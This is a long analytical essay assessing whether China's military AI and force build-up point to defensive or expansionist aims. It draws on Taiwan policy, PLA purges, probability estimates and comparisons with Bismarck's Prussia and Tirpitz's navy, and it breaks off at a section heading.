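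Chinese specialists have written about AI's role in this danger for years, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* summarises their debate. A 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology worried that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argued last year that American use of AI in nuclear command would lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences.

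Other Chinese experts disagree. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* pointed out that drones with ordinary explosives can do little damage to a hardened silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. China can also hide launchers in mountain caves, and no navy could afford enough underwater drones to search whole oceans. Some American analysts reason similarly. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* summarises an interview in which the two speakers accept that AI could help to track submarines and mobile missiles but think physics and countermeasures set severe limits. If they are right, AI might raise the chance of finding a launcher in the example from 60 per cent to only 65, and 24 launchers would survive instead of 26.

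China's missile submarines are worse protected than its missile trucks. It has six, all much noisier than their American and Russian counterparts. DW reports that enemy sensors easily locate them in the shallow waters near China, and that control of Taiwan would give them direct access to the deep Pacific. A government could therefore want the island partly to make its deterrent safer, though taking it for that reason would still be conquest. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* reports a study in which Chinese defence scientists claimed that AI could make escape nearly impossible for submarines. If so, the American submarines that carry most of Washington's deterrent would also be at risk.

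The American government rejects the complaint, at least in part. Washington is planning Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country, which the Pentagon official Marc Berkowitz defended this April as a way to strengthen deterrence. According to Gertz (2026), Berkowitz replied to Beijing and Moscow that they call American vulnerability stabilising but refuse to accept the same for themselves. He also said that rivals' new missiles threaten America's own second strike, Lokmat Times reported. Washington and Beijing therefore now both describe their build-ups as protecting their ability to retaliate.

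Washington's position seems to be softening. It has traditionally refused to acknowledge that the United States and China could each destroy the other after being attacked, but the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to acknowledging this year that they could. According to the CSIS calculations, an American president could not safely use the advantage, because the United States would have to hold back perhaps half its deployed warheads to deter Russia and its conventional missiles could not reach the silos deep inland.

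Beijing's fear is probably sincere, since Chinese specialists have discussed it at length among themselves and the calculations behind it are sound. The state has also acted on it. China's 2015 defence white paper gave priority to early warning and rapid response. According to the Arms Control Association, a later white paper on arms control blamed American missile defence for threatening strategic stability. The fear is a good explanation for AI that sorts radar warnings, protects command networks or guards the waters where Chinese submarines patrol, but it does not explain much of the rest of the programme.

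Even the nuclear evidence is mixed. China is putting much of its new money into silos, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) lists among the main elements of the expansion. Silos are a poor way to survive a first strike because commercial satellites can photograph them. Cunningham's continuing research suggests that the build-up has been faster since 2019 mainly because of a domestic change in who influences nuclear strategy. A more secure deterrent would also make it safer for China to fight a conventional war over Taiwan, because Washington could not credibly threaten to escalate. An expansionist government would therefore want such a deterrent as much as a government that feared attack.

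### Inexperienced officers and distrusted commanders

The PLA has tried to make up for its lack of combat experience by studying other countries' wars, and Kania suggests this inexperience may lead it to adopt unmanned equipment sooner than it otherwise would. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may use more advanced AI to make up for weaknesses it recognises in its own commanders. PLA writers also complain that these commanders know too little about AI, so the officers who most need its help may struggle to judge its advice.

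The Chinese military's lack of combat experience is a domestic condition, but it matters only if the military expects to fight, and it would matter as much in an invasion as in defence.

The Party's distrust of its generals is a more purely domestic cause. A wave of purges began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Nine officers were purged in October 2025, according to the China Leadership Monitor. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran operational planning. According to War on the Rocks, 29 of the 43 purged generals and admirals in the Pentagon's latest list were senior operational commanders. By one estimate that Lim cites, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have a permanent holder.

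Lim argues that the purges and the AI programme both come from Xi's wish to control an army whose competence he doubts. The purges remove officers he distrusts, and software is supposed to make up for their lost experience. But Xi called for faster intelligentization almost six years before the first of these purges, so they cannot have started the programme. They could have increased demand for decision-support systems in 2023 and 2024, when the PLA published the requests that the CSET researchers studied. They would have done little to increase demand for sonar or satellite software, which a navy would want however good its admirals were.

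Analysts also disagree about why Xi is purging officers. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the officers' careers and found more support for the view that Xi is cleaning up corruption-prone parts of the PLA so that it will be ready for combat by 2027. If so, the purges serve a military aim, although Wuthnow thinks their scale has probably delayed it. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, thinks both politics and readiness may have played a part. Xi has not filled the empty seats quickly, though he could have, which fits Lim's view that he values loyalty above smooth command.

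### What Lim's count can show

Lim's count of articles in the PLA's newspaper bears on whether the Party wants machines to replace its commanders. Articles affirming the commander's final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but their share of all the newspaper's articles about AI rose only from 4.7 per cent to 6.1 per cent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the insistence on human authority hardly grew relative to them. Most of the rise therefore reflects the newspaper's increased coverage of AI and command.

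A search for set phrases such as "the commander decides" finds those phrases reliably but misses arguments made in other words. The count shows that the PLA's official position has stayed the same for eight years while its enthusiasm for AI has grown. It does not show how much authority the PLA's software has in practice, and it is only indirect evidence of what Xi wants.

Lim reads the articles as the view of a military institution that rejects replacing commanders with AI, while Xi imposes the change from above. But the newspaper belongs to Xi's own Central Military Commission, so the formula it repeats may be his policy. A leader who distrusts his commanders has good reason to keep them formally responsible, because he can punish a general for a lost battle but not a program. Lim found that the articles defend human command on operational grounds more than 20 times as often as on grounds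 of Party control, but acknowledges that operational language can serve political ends.

The count therefore weakens the idea that China plans to hand command to machines, but not the more modest idea that its leaders distrust their officers and want a second opinion on their reports. Neither idea has much bearing on whether China's aims abroad are expansionist.

### Industrial policy and internal security

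Some military AI probably exists because the state pays companies to produce it. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", which combines civilian and military research, Beijing offers subsidies and tax breaks to technology companies that adapt civilian products for the PLA, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. The search company Baidu set up a laboratory with a CETC institute to work on command systems, and Tsinghua University in Beijing planned one for military AI with support from the Central Military Commission. Kania notes that Chinese officials closely studied the successes of American defence research when they designed the policy, so this domestic policy is partly an imitation of American practice.

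Subsidies lead companies to look for military uses for products they already make, such as robots and batteries. Local officials and university presidents gain money and favour by joining in. A programme that grows this way will contain many projects that military leaders did not consider necessary. Chinese leaders also hope that military research will help the economy, and one major general linked the PLA's search for new kinds of combat power to the country's "vigorous economic development".

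Internal security explains less of the PLA's modernisation than its loyalty to the Party might suggest. Tirk points out that a separate force, the People's Armed Police, now handles unrest and terrorism. Beijing put it under the sole command of the Central Military Commission in 2018, and it has large forces in the main cities and in Xinjiang and Tibet. The PLA's modernisation goals would do little to help it suppress protests. Tirk allows for exceptions, including the Hong Kong garrison, border troops and the military districts in Tibet and Xinjiang, and the PLA's requests for loudspeakers and deepfake equipment for Tibet fit these. The PLA's preparations for war against other states do not show which side would start one.

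### How much would exist without a foreign aim

Even if China had no claims beyond the territory it controls and expected no attack, it would still have one of the world's largest armed forces, with warehouses to manage, vehicles to maintain, computer networks to protect and soldiers to monitor. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications often discuss AI for supply, transport and repairs. Subsidised companies would still offer their products, and a Party worried about loyalty would still want software to check its officers' reports. Some research into recognition and unmanned vehicles would continue because other armed forces were doing it.

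But the main theme of the publications that Wang and colleagues read was the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Without a likely opponent, the PLA would need much less of this software. Nobody has sorted Chinese military AI spending by purpose. A rough guess is that about a quarter of the projects would go ahead without any foreign aim, and perhaps a smaller share of the spending, since managing a warehouse costs less than tracking submarines.

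China would build most of the same military AI if it feared an American attack but had no territorial ambitions, or if it felt safe but still wanted Taiwan. In both cases the PLA would be preparing against the same American ships, satellites and bases.

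## Judging the Taiwan case

In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would use sonar software, ship tracking, drone swarms and deepfakes at the same time. Whether that use would be defensive depends on which status quo an analyst starts from, and Beijing and Taipei describe different ones.

### One island, two baselines

The Qing dynasty annexed Taiwan in the 1680s and ceded it to Japan in 1895. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. The Republic's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, lost the civil war to the Communists and fled there in 1949. Taiwan has had a separate government ever since. It issues its own passports and commands its own armed forces, as Anders, Pak and Chen-Wernick (2026) point out in *Averting War*.

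Beijing argues that there is one China, that the People's Republic became its government in 1949, and that sovereignty over Taiwan passed to it. Chinese officials cite the Cairo Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies promised to return the island to China, and the 1971 UN resolution that gave Beijing China's seat. Opponents reply that the resolution does not mention Taiwan, and that Japan renounced the island in its 1951 peace treaty without naming a new owner. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, adds in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* that Taiwan has never belonged to the People's Republic. Schriver's point matters most for judging motive, because expansion means gaining more than a state has now, even if it has an old claim to what it gains.

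About a dozen states, including the Vatican, still recognise Taipei, though Nauru stopped doing so in January 2024. Most others recognise Beijing but word their positions on Taiwan carefully. Japan declared in 1972 that it understood and respected China's position that Taiwan is an inalienable part of its territory, while the United States only acknowledged that position when it recognised Beijing in 1979. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP note in *Ten More for Taiwan* that Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act the same year. Under the act, Washington regards any attempt to settle the island's future by non-peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace in the Western Pacific.

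Few people in Taiwan want to join the People's Republic. National Chengchi University in Taipei has polled the public for decades, and most people prefer some version of the status quo to immediate independence or immediate unification. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and which Schriver now chairs, reported in November that an overwhelming majority oppose political integration, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月*. So unification in the near future would almost certainly require coercion, even if there were no fighting.

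| Act | Measured from today's control | Measured from Beijing's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA lands an army on Taiwan | Conquest | Recovery of Chinese territory from rebels |
| Taipei declares formal independence | No territory changes hands | China loses a province |
| American ships break a Chinese blockade | Help for the victim of an attack | Foreign intervention in a civil war |
| The Chinese coast guard questions a cargo ship east of Taiwan | New control over waters that China did not police | Ordinary policing |
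| PLA software tracks American carriers during a landing | Cover for conquest | Protection against foreign attack |

Who controls a territory today is a better baseline for judging motive than who claims it, because everyone can observe control. If we judged by claims, every claimant would count as a defender, including Iraq when it annexed Kuwait as a lost province. Beijing can fairly object that since the 1970s, peace in the Taiwan Strait has also depended on leaving the island's legal status unsettled, and that a declaration of independence would end this without any use of force. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* argues that Washington has eroded its One China Policy and that Chinese military actions have undermined Beijing's professed support for peaceful reunification.

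### Preventing independence and forcing unification

Chinese officials often present their threat of force as a way to prevent Taiwanese independence. But China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 also allows "non-peaceful means" if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted. Beijing could declare them exhausted even if Taiwan kept the status quo.

Beijing needs a much more credible threat to force Taiwan to unify than to prevent it from declaring independence. Suppose Taiwan's leaders value formal independence at 20 more than the present arrangement, and expect to lose 500 if China bombards the island. A 10 per cent chance of bombardment is an expected loss of 50, which is enough to stop a declaration. Now suppose Beijing demands unification, and they value self-government at 400. They would give in only if they thought refusal carried more than an 80 per cent chance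 of bombardment, since 0.8 × 500 = 400.

Expansion and deterrence both require missiles, aircraft and ships that can isolate Taiwan. Both also require counter-intervention forces, because China cannot credibly threaten the island if the American fleet can protect it. Unlike deterrence, taking the island requires China to carry an army across about 130 kilometres of sea, keep it supplied and then govern some 23 million people.

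China probably already has enough military power to prevent Taiwanese independence. Digi24's *Ce s-ar întâmpla dacă China ar ataca Taiwanul* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, which concluded that China cannot conquer Taiwan but can do massive damage to it at any time, and that this danger deters a declaration of independence. If so, forces useful mainly for occupying Taiwan are hard to explain as insurance against independence.

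China is building some of those forces. The Department of War reports that China has six army brigades trained for amphibious assault and that troops practise at large sites built to resemble places in Taiwan. *Taiwan* (2025), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, lists large assault ships and mobile piers among China's new capabilities. Mobile piers let ships unload heavy vehicles where there is no working port. They might also help after an earthquake, but they are far more than China would need to retake an islet.

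The evidence on ordinary landing ships points the other way. The Department of War sees no sign that the navy is greatly increasing its numbers of tank landing ships and medium landing craft, although the navy almost certainly cannot carry enough troops for a large invasion. Civilian ferries may be meant to fill the gap, since the navy trains with them. An analyst who starts at even odds that China wants Taiwan, and thinks the piers are three times as likely if it does than if it doesn't, would reach 75 per cent. The lack of a large increase in landing ships should lower that only a little, because ferries and piers partly replace them. If she thinks this lack is 0.8 times as likely if China wants Taiwan as if it doesn't, she ends at 71 per cent.

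Beijing's political conduct also looks like an attempt to force unification. The Department of War notes that in 2024 and 2025 Chinese leaders repeatedly left the word "peaceful" out of major statements on unification, although China's Taiwan policy office later said that peaceful unification remained the basic policy. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes an August 2024 paper in which scholars at a think tank in Xiamen, across the strait from Taiwan, urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for the island immediately to prepare for unification. The proposal doesn't commit Xi to anything, but scholars would be unlikely to plan Taiwan's administration if Beijing only wanted to keep the island from declaring independence.

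### What AI would add

Enforcing a blockade of Taiwan would largely involve working out which ships are heading for its ports, which to stop, and which belong to countries that Beijing would rather not offend. Software trained on normal shipping traffic can flag unusual ships, so a modest number of patrol ships could police a large area. The same software would help China watch for smugglers, or protect its own trade if another country tried to blockade it.

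In an invasion, AI would help mostly with timing. The PLA would have to win control of the air and sea, land in the right weather and build up its forces ashore faster than Taiwan could bring troops to the beach. Planning software could reschedule ships and supplies as losses mounted, and unmanned vehicles could go in ahead of soldiers. The PLA already trains with unmanned systems that could support a landing or fighting in a city. AI would help least with sea transport, because the PLA would still need ships to carry tanks across the strait. Sea transport is also the PLA's greatest shortfall, and preparations in this area are the best evidence of its aims.

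AI would probably help most with counter-intervention. The Department of War describes Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as the PLA's core idea for fighting the United States. Under it, commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to quickly find weak points in American forces, then strike them from several directions at once. Last year the Commission reported, according to Fox News' *China military reaches 'war footing' with new missile silos*, that China had unveiled an AI-aided jamming system able to detect and suppress American radar signals as far away as Guam, the Marshall Islands and Alaska, though this claim has not been tested in war.

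### The 2027 date

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that China might move on Taiwan by 2027. Mint's *China isn't rushing Taiwan—it's squeezing it slowly* describes how this "Davidson window" came to dominate Western discussion. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by 2027, and many people took this to mean Xi had set a date for war.

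China's own 2027 goal is vaguer. The Central Military Commission adopted it in late 2019, and Beijing announced it in October 2020. The Takshashila Institution's *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026) recounts that Shen Ming-shih of Taiwan's National Defence University told his government that month that the goal replaced the expiring 2020 deadline for mechanising the PLA. August 2027 is also the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The institution concludes that 2027 is a milestone for capability. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, was more worried, and warned in 2021 that China would be fully able to invade by 2025. China didn't invade, but that doesn't show he was wrong about its ability to do so.

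The Department of War gave the strongest official account in December 2025. According to its summary, Beijing wants the PLA to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and expects that it will be. In the more guarded body of the document, the department links this goal to winning at acceptable cost, deterring or restraining the United States, and keeping other countries out of the war. It also judges that Chinese leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off American forces, so Beijing may well have set the target without being confident of meeting it.

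Three months later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. It expected Beijing to keep preparing for unification without a war, while the PLA developed the means to use force if ordered. It reported that Chinese officials see a landing as extremely difficult and likely to fail, especially if the United States intervened. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that the assessment contradicts the common interpretation of Burns's remarks. The Washington Times (2026) complained that it minimised the threat.

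By November the Commission was looking beyond 2027 and described the next 24 months as a possible turning point, because Beijing would use Taiwan's local elections of 28 November and its presidential election of 2028 to judge whether political pressure was working. If Xi lost confidence in that pressure while the PLA grew stronger, the Commission expected a greater risk of a blockade or a quarantine (a blockade presented as law enforcement). It thought China was developing these options to get what it wants without a full invasion. It also found that purges had given Xi more personal control over decisions about war than any leader since Mao, yet its report still described steady progress towards the 2027 goal.

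The Asia Society, an American research and cultural institution, published its own study on 1 December. World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限* reports that the study concluded that 2027 is not a deadline for taking Taiwan and that existing deterrence still holds against a major attack. Most of these authors would probably accept Schriver's description of August 2027 as a "be-ready-by date".

Experts disagree more about what Beijing will do with its forces than about when. In a series that Brookings (2026) published with the research organisation RAND, some of the five contributors saw a long effort to wear down Taiwan's will, while others thought China was prepared and planning to seize the island. Four of the five believed that outsiders could influence Beijing's choice.

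The absence of a plan for 2027 is only modest evidence that China's aims are defensive. A government that wanted Taiwan would have good reasons to wait, so the probability that it would let 2027 pass might be 0.7. For a purely defensive government, the probability might be 0.98. On these figures, an analyst would lower her estimate that China wants the island from 50 per cent to about 42.

### Why Beijing has held back

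David Finkelstein, a retired American army officer at the Asia Society, lists six possible reasons why Beijing has not used force. It may still prefer peaceful unification, believe time is on its side, or think its present pressure is working. It may also fear the political consequences of losing, doubt the PLA's ability to fight, or be allowing for American intervention.

All six are reasons to wait, which China would need only if it wanted Taiwan. Better military AI could weaken three of them. If it made the PLA look more competent and American ships easier to find, Xi would have less reason to doubt his forces, fear defeat or worry about Washington. AI would have much less effect on his belief in peaceful unification, which depends on Taiwanese voters. Lyle Morris, also at the Asia Society, expects the 2028 election to affect Xi's view of the chances of peaceful unification, because Beijing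 thinks President Lai Ching-te's party is gradually moving Taiwan further from the mainland.

Xi's doubts about the PLA appear well founded. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, draws partly on interviews with military operators from six places, including Taiwan, India and Japan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. It found that PLA units could be slowed by disputes or delayed decisions in battle because a commander and a political commissar share authority. It calls submarine warfare the navy's "Achilles heel". The PLA could also struggle to find and hit targets that its planners had not chosen in advance, and corruption has led to falsified training certificates and maintenance records.

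Jones and colleagues chose to study the PLA's weaknesses because they think other research dwells on its strengths, so their findings are not a balanced assessment. They acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area and that any armed force, including the American one, would struggle in a war over Taiwan. Their list still helps to show which weaknesses AI could fix. Recognition software might speed up the search for moving targets and submarines. But AI is unlikely to settle disagreements between commissars and commanders, which are political, and false maintenance logs would mislead a program as easily as they mislead a general.

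### Conduct around the island

Chinese pressure on Taiwan has grown, and some of the increase has followed events that Beijing resents. The PLA's two large exercises in 2024 both followed speeches by Lai and simulated a blockade. It began another, Justice Mission 2025, on 29 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*). That exercise included live fire and came less than two weeks after Washington announced a very large arms package for Taiwan. A defensive China might respond in this way to what it saw as steps towards independence.

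China's daily military activity around Taiwan is harder to explain as a response to events. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 972 Chinese military aircraft in 2021 in its air defence identification zone, where it asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. It counted 1,733 in 2022, 1,703 in 2023 and 3,067 in 2024. The jump in 2024, the year Lai took office, after little change in 2023, gives some support to the idea that Beijing reacts to events. But naval activity rose in both years. Between five and nine Chinese warships were near Taiwan on 27 per cent of days in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and about 75 per cent in 2024. Mira Rapp-Hooper, an American Asia specialist, told a House committee that such pressure is meant partly to demoralise the Taiwanese and degrade the status quo (Rapp-Hooper (2026), in *PRC Coercive Innovation in the Face of Taiwan's Resilience*).

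In June this year, Chinese coast guard ships began their first "law enforcement" operation in the waters east of Taiwan. AFP's *China signals 'new normal' with coast guard patrols off Taiwan's east* (2026) reports that they radioed three passing cargo ships to ask about crew numbers and destination ports, and that a Singapore-flagged container ship answered. The coast guard ships mostly stayed 74 to 124 nautical miles from the shore, and a second group relieved the first in July. A coast guard spokesman told Xinhua that the patrols protected navigation and fishermen, including "Taiwan compatriots", in waters under China's jurisdiction. The patrols were still under way on 31 July, when Taipei condemned them as an attempt to expand Beijing's control (Reuters, *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei*, 2026).

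The patrols are a good example of gaining control without a battle. Schriver points out that a captain who needs to keep his insurance will find it easiest to answer the radio, and that a Chinese ship that rescues a fisherman exercises a state's authority while everyone praises the rescue. Su Tzu-yun, a military expert in Taipei, thinks the radio checks also rehearse a quarantine. The checks would also give any traffic-sorting software useful training data, though nobody has shown that the coast guard uses them that way.

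Chinese state media presented the patrols as a defensive response to talks between Japan and the Philippines about drawing a boundary in those waters. The Commission agreed in its 2026 report that Beijing meant partly to challenge Japan's jurisdiction there. But the patrols began in a year when the Trump administration was postponing arms sales to Taiwan and describing them as a bargaining chip. If fear of Washington drove Chinese pressure, that pressure should have eased then. Beijing did soften in some respects. *The Fragile Stability of Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026), which draws on talks among American, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese experts, reports that tensions and rhetoric had eased in recent months, mainly because of domestic politics. Calmer language alongside more ships at sea is consistent with a government that wants Taiwan but hopes to avoid a war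 over it.

Other analysts expect that pattern to continue. James Siebens of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and his colleagues think China has compelling reasons to avoid a full invasion and would much rather use political warfare and coercion (China Focus' *Interview with James Siebens on Taiwan and China's Strategy*). Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution calls the approach a "campaign of exhaustion". They are probably right about the method China prefers, but China would prefer it whether or not it meant to stop at Taiwan.

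### Would China stop at Taiwan?

Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, made the fullest stepping-stone argument in *The Strategy of Denial* (2021). He reasoned that a China that wanted to dominate Asia would face a coalition too strong to defeat at once, so it would try to beat the members one by one, in wars small enough that the others stayed out. Taiwan would be a natural first target because it is close to China and has few formal allies, and because other Asian governments would judge from America's response what it would do for them. After a quick success there, China could turn to the Philippines from a better position and against a weaker coalition.

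Colby's argument describes well how an expansionist China would proceed, but it starts from the possibility that China is expansionist and does not show that it is. It justifies caution about what China might do from Taiwan. The same is true of the *Foreign Affairs* analysis that Digi24 summarises, whose prediction that Chinese ambitions would grow applies only after China has conquered Taiwan.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Caitlin Talmadge argue in *Then What?* (2022) that holding Taiwan would help Chinese forces mainly by improving their underwater surveillance. China could place listening devices off Taiwan's east coast, hear ships and submarines far out in the Philippine Sea, and pass their positions to missile crews on the mainland. Good recognition software would make these devices more valuable, because they record far more noise than people can sort through. AI may therefore increase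 Taiwan's military value to Beijing as well as Beijing's chances of taking it.

Taiwan's military value also gives the United States a motive for keeping China out. Brookings' *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* lists location among the reasons Washington has supported the island, along with its economy and its democracy. American intelligence reports that Beijing believes Washington is using Taiwan to hold back China's rise, and Americans strengthen that belief when they stress the island's location.

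The best evidence that China would stop is that its claims have not grown with its power, a point central to Kang and his co-authors' argument. A paper published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2026), which favours a restrained American foreign policy, makes a similar point about Taiwan. Its author finds that Beijing's statements have been consistent for more than three decades and that only its ability to carry out its threats has changed. He thinks an invasion would be very risky even after 2027 and would do China serious long-term harm. Jones and colleagues add that the PLA would find it difficult to operate beyond the island chain that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, because it has limited air and sea transport and few overseas bases.

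Ability does affect behaviour, though. According to APARC's *The Taiwan Temptation*, Chinese leaders once regarded a military campaign against Taiwan as a fantasy and now consider it a real possibility. They openly claimed the island throughout. Beijing has no comparable claim to Luzon or to Japan's main islands. Some Chinese commentators have questioned Japan's title to Okinawa, and an official claim to it would be a serious warning that China's aims were growing.

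An analyst who had put 40 per cent on open-ended expansion, 40 on a limited claim and 20 on pure defence after considering China's landing forces can then take into account that China's claims have not changed. If she gives unchanged claims a probability of 0.5 under open-ended expansion and 0.9 under each of the others, her estimates become about 27 per cent for open-ended expansion, 49 for a limited claim and 24 for pure defence. The inputs are guesses, but it is reasonable to lower the estimate for open-ended expansion.

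### The South China Sea and the Indian border

China's other disputes show how it behaves towards weaker neighbours when it believes its claim is strong. In the South China Sea, where an international tribunal rejected its claim to historic rights in 2016, it has enforced old claims much harder. Its coast guard spent 313 days around Luconia Shoals, off Malaysia, in 2024, up from 162 in 2019. In September 2025 Beijing declared a nature reserve of more than 3,500 hectares at Scarborough Reef, which the Philippines also claims, and required foreigners to get approval to enter.

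China treats neighbours that show restraint more mildly, but it still puts pressure on them. Malaysia challenges China less directly than the Philippines does, and China has used less force against it. Even so, Beijing demanded that Malaysia stop exploring for oil and gas in parts of its own exclusive economic zone, the waters where international law gives it rights to resources. That demand is hard to explain as a response to an American threat. China has also compromised. In July 2024 it reached a provisional deal with Manila over supplies to a Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal, but it kept pressing at other reefs.

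China's conduct on the Indian border fits a limited claim better. China claims most of the state of Arunachal Pradesh and counts it among its core interests. It overran much of that territory in 1962 and then withdrew, though partly because winter was about to close the passes behind its troops. Soldiers from both countries died in a clash further west in 2020, and in 2024 the two governments agreed to pull back from the remaining points of confrontation. The PLA still trains for war at high altitude, but it has not tried to retake Arunachal Pradesh, even though China is far stronger relative to India than it was in 1962.

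## Comparing China with earlier armed powers

China has not yet been able to take Taiwan with losses its leaders would accept, so nobody can observe what it would do once it could. For Prussia under Bismarck, Germany from 1898, Japan from 1931 to 1941, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, historians know what happened next, and they can often read what the leaders told one another in private. The same five questions apply to each case: what the state claimed, what it built, how its leaders justified the weapons, what they did once they were able, and what the archives later showed about motive.

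Most of these cases are famous because they ended in war, so they cannot show how often armed powers turn out to be aggressive. They are more useful for testing kinds of evidence, because an analyst can check which signs available at the time correctly indicated a country's aims.

### Prussia: a limited claim, then restraint

Prussia wanted to lead a united Germany that excluded Austria. When Otto von Bismarck became its chief minister in 1862, the king was enlarging the army against the wishes of parliament, and Bismarck funded the expansion without a lawful budget. He made little effort to present the army as defensive. He told a parliamentary committee that "iron and blood" would decide the great questions of the day, not speeches and majority votes.

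Prussia then fought three wars in seven years. It fought alongside Austria to take Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864, then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Bismarck was often deceitful. He shortened a telegram about the king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it sounded insulting, and France declared war. The quarrel had begun over a plan to put a German prince on the Spanish throne. Bismarck denied supporting the plan, but German files published in 1957 showed that he had promoted it.

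In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, the British Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907) argued that these gains were part of one long policy, in which Prussian rulers since Frederick the Great had set out to turn a small state into a big one.

The three wars were a poor guide to the next twenty years. Bismarck stayed in office until 1890 with the strongest army in Europe and did not start another war there. He described Germany as satisfied, and in 1887 he rejected senior generals' calls for a preventive attack on Russia. Crowe noted that Bismarck dreaded a hostile coalition, above all one between France and Russia. Lord Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, recalled that Bismarck personally opposed acquiring colonies because they would weaken the army that kept France in check. In notes that Gooch and Temperley published in *British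 Documents on the Origins of the War* (1928), Sanderson added that Bismarck took up colonies mainly to avoid a defeat in parliament.

Bismarck's Prussia is the best precedent for a limited claim, but it also shows how hard it is to recognise one in advance, because Prussia's army, wars and lies before 1871 would have looked much the same if it had meant to dominate Europe.

Germany's later restraint is only partly reassuring. By taking Alsace and part of Lorraine, Germany made a lasting enemy of France and then needed more soldiers and allies to protect them. The restraint also depended heavily on Bismarck. After Kaiser William II dismissed him in 1890, later chancellors inherited the army without the same fear of coalitions. If China took Taiwan and meant to stop there, it would still face frightened neighbours, and Xi's successor, who might not share that intention, would inherit his army.

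### Germany from 1898: a fleet for deterrence

Germany's claims became vaguer as its power grew. Its ministers spoke of "a place in the sun" without listing the territories they wanted. But its naval programme was precise. A law of 1898 set the battle fleet at 19 battleships, and another in 1900 doubled it to 38.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, justified it with his "risk theory". The fleet only had to be strong enough that Britain, even in winning, would lose too many ships to be safe from its other rivals. For example, if Britain had 60 battleships, Germany 38, and France and Russia 40 between them, and Britain lost 30 ships defeating Germany, its remaining 30 would be outnumbered by the French and Russian fleets. A British government that understood this would avoid the war.

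Chinese counter-intervention forces depend on similar reasoning. If the United States lost several carriers off Taiwan, it could not easily meet its commitments in Europe and the Middle East. The German fleet still alarmed Britain, which lay just across the North Sea and imported much of its food. British leaders also wondered why the strongest land power in Europe needed such a fleet.

In private, Tirpitz described less defensive aims. In a secret memorandum of June 1897, he told the Kaiser that England was Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and that Germany needed a fleet against it as a political instrument. He hoped Britain would make concessions overseas to avoid the risk of war. So he meant the fleet both to deter an attack and to gain things Germany did not have. Historians have also found domestic motives, since the programme gave work to shipyards and steelworks and rallied middle-class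 voters behind the Crown.

The risk theory failed because it assumed that Britain would keep quarrelling with France and Russia. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and it built more warships than Germany. Historians long treated these agreements as a response to the German threat. Some now doubt this, because France and Russia could threaten Britain's colonies, so Britain had good reasons to make peace with them anyway.

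Germany's naval negotiations with Britain are better evidence of its aims than the ships it built. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss a naval agreement. German leaders would slow their shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war on the Continent. Britain offered to promise not to join any unprovoked attack on Germany, but Berlin found that insufficient. This suggests that Germany wanted a free hand against its neighbours, though a government that feared a war on two fronts would also have wanted Britain to stay out.

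### Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply

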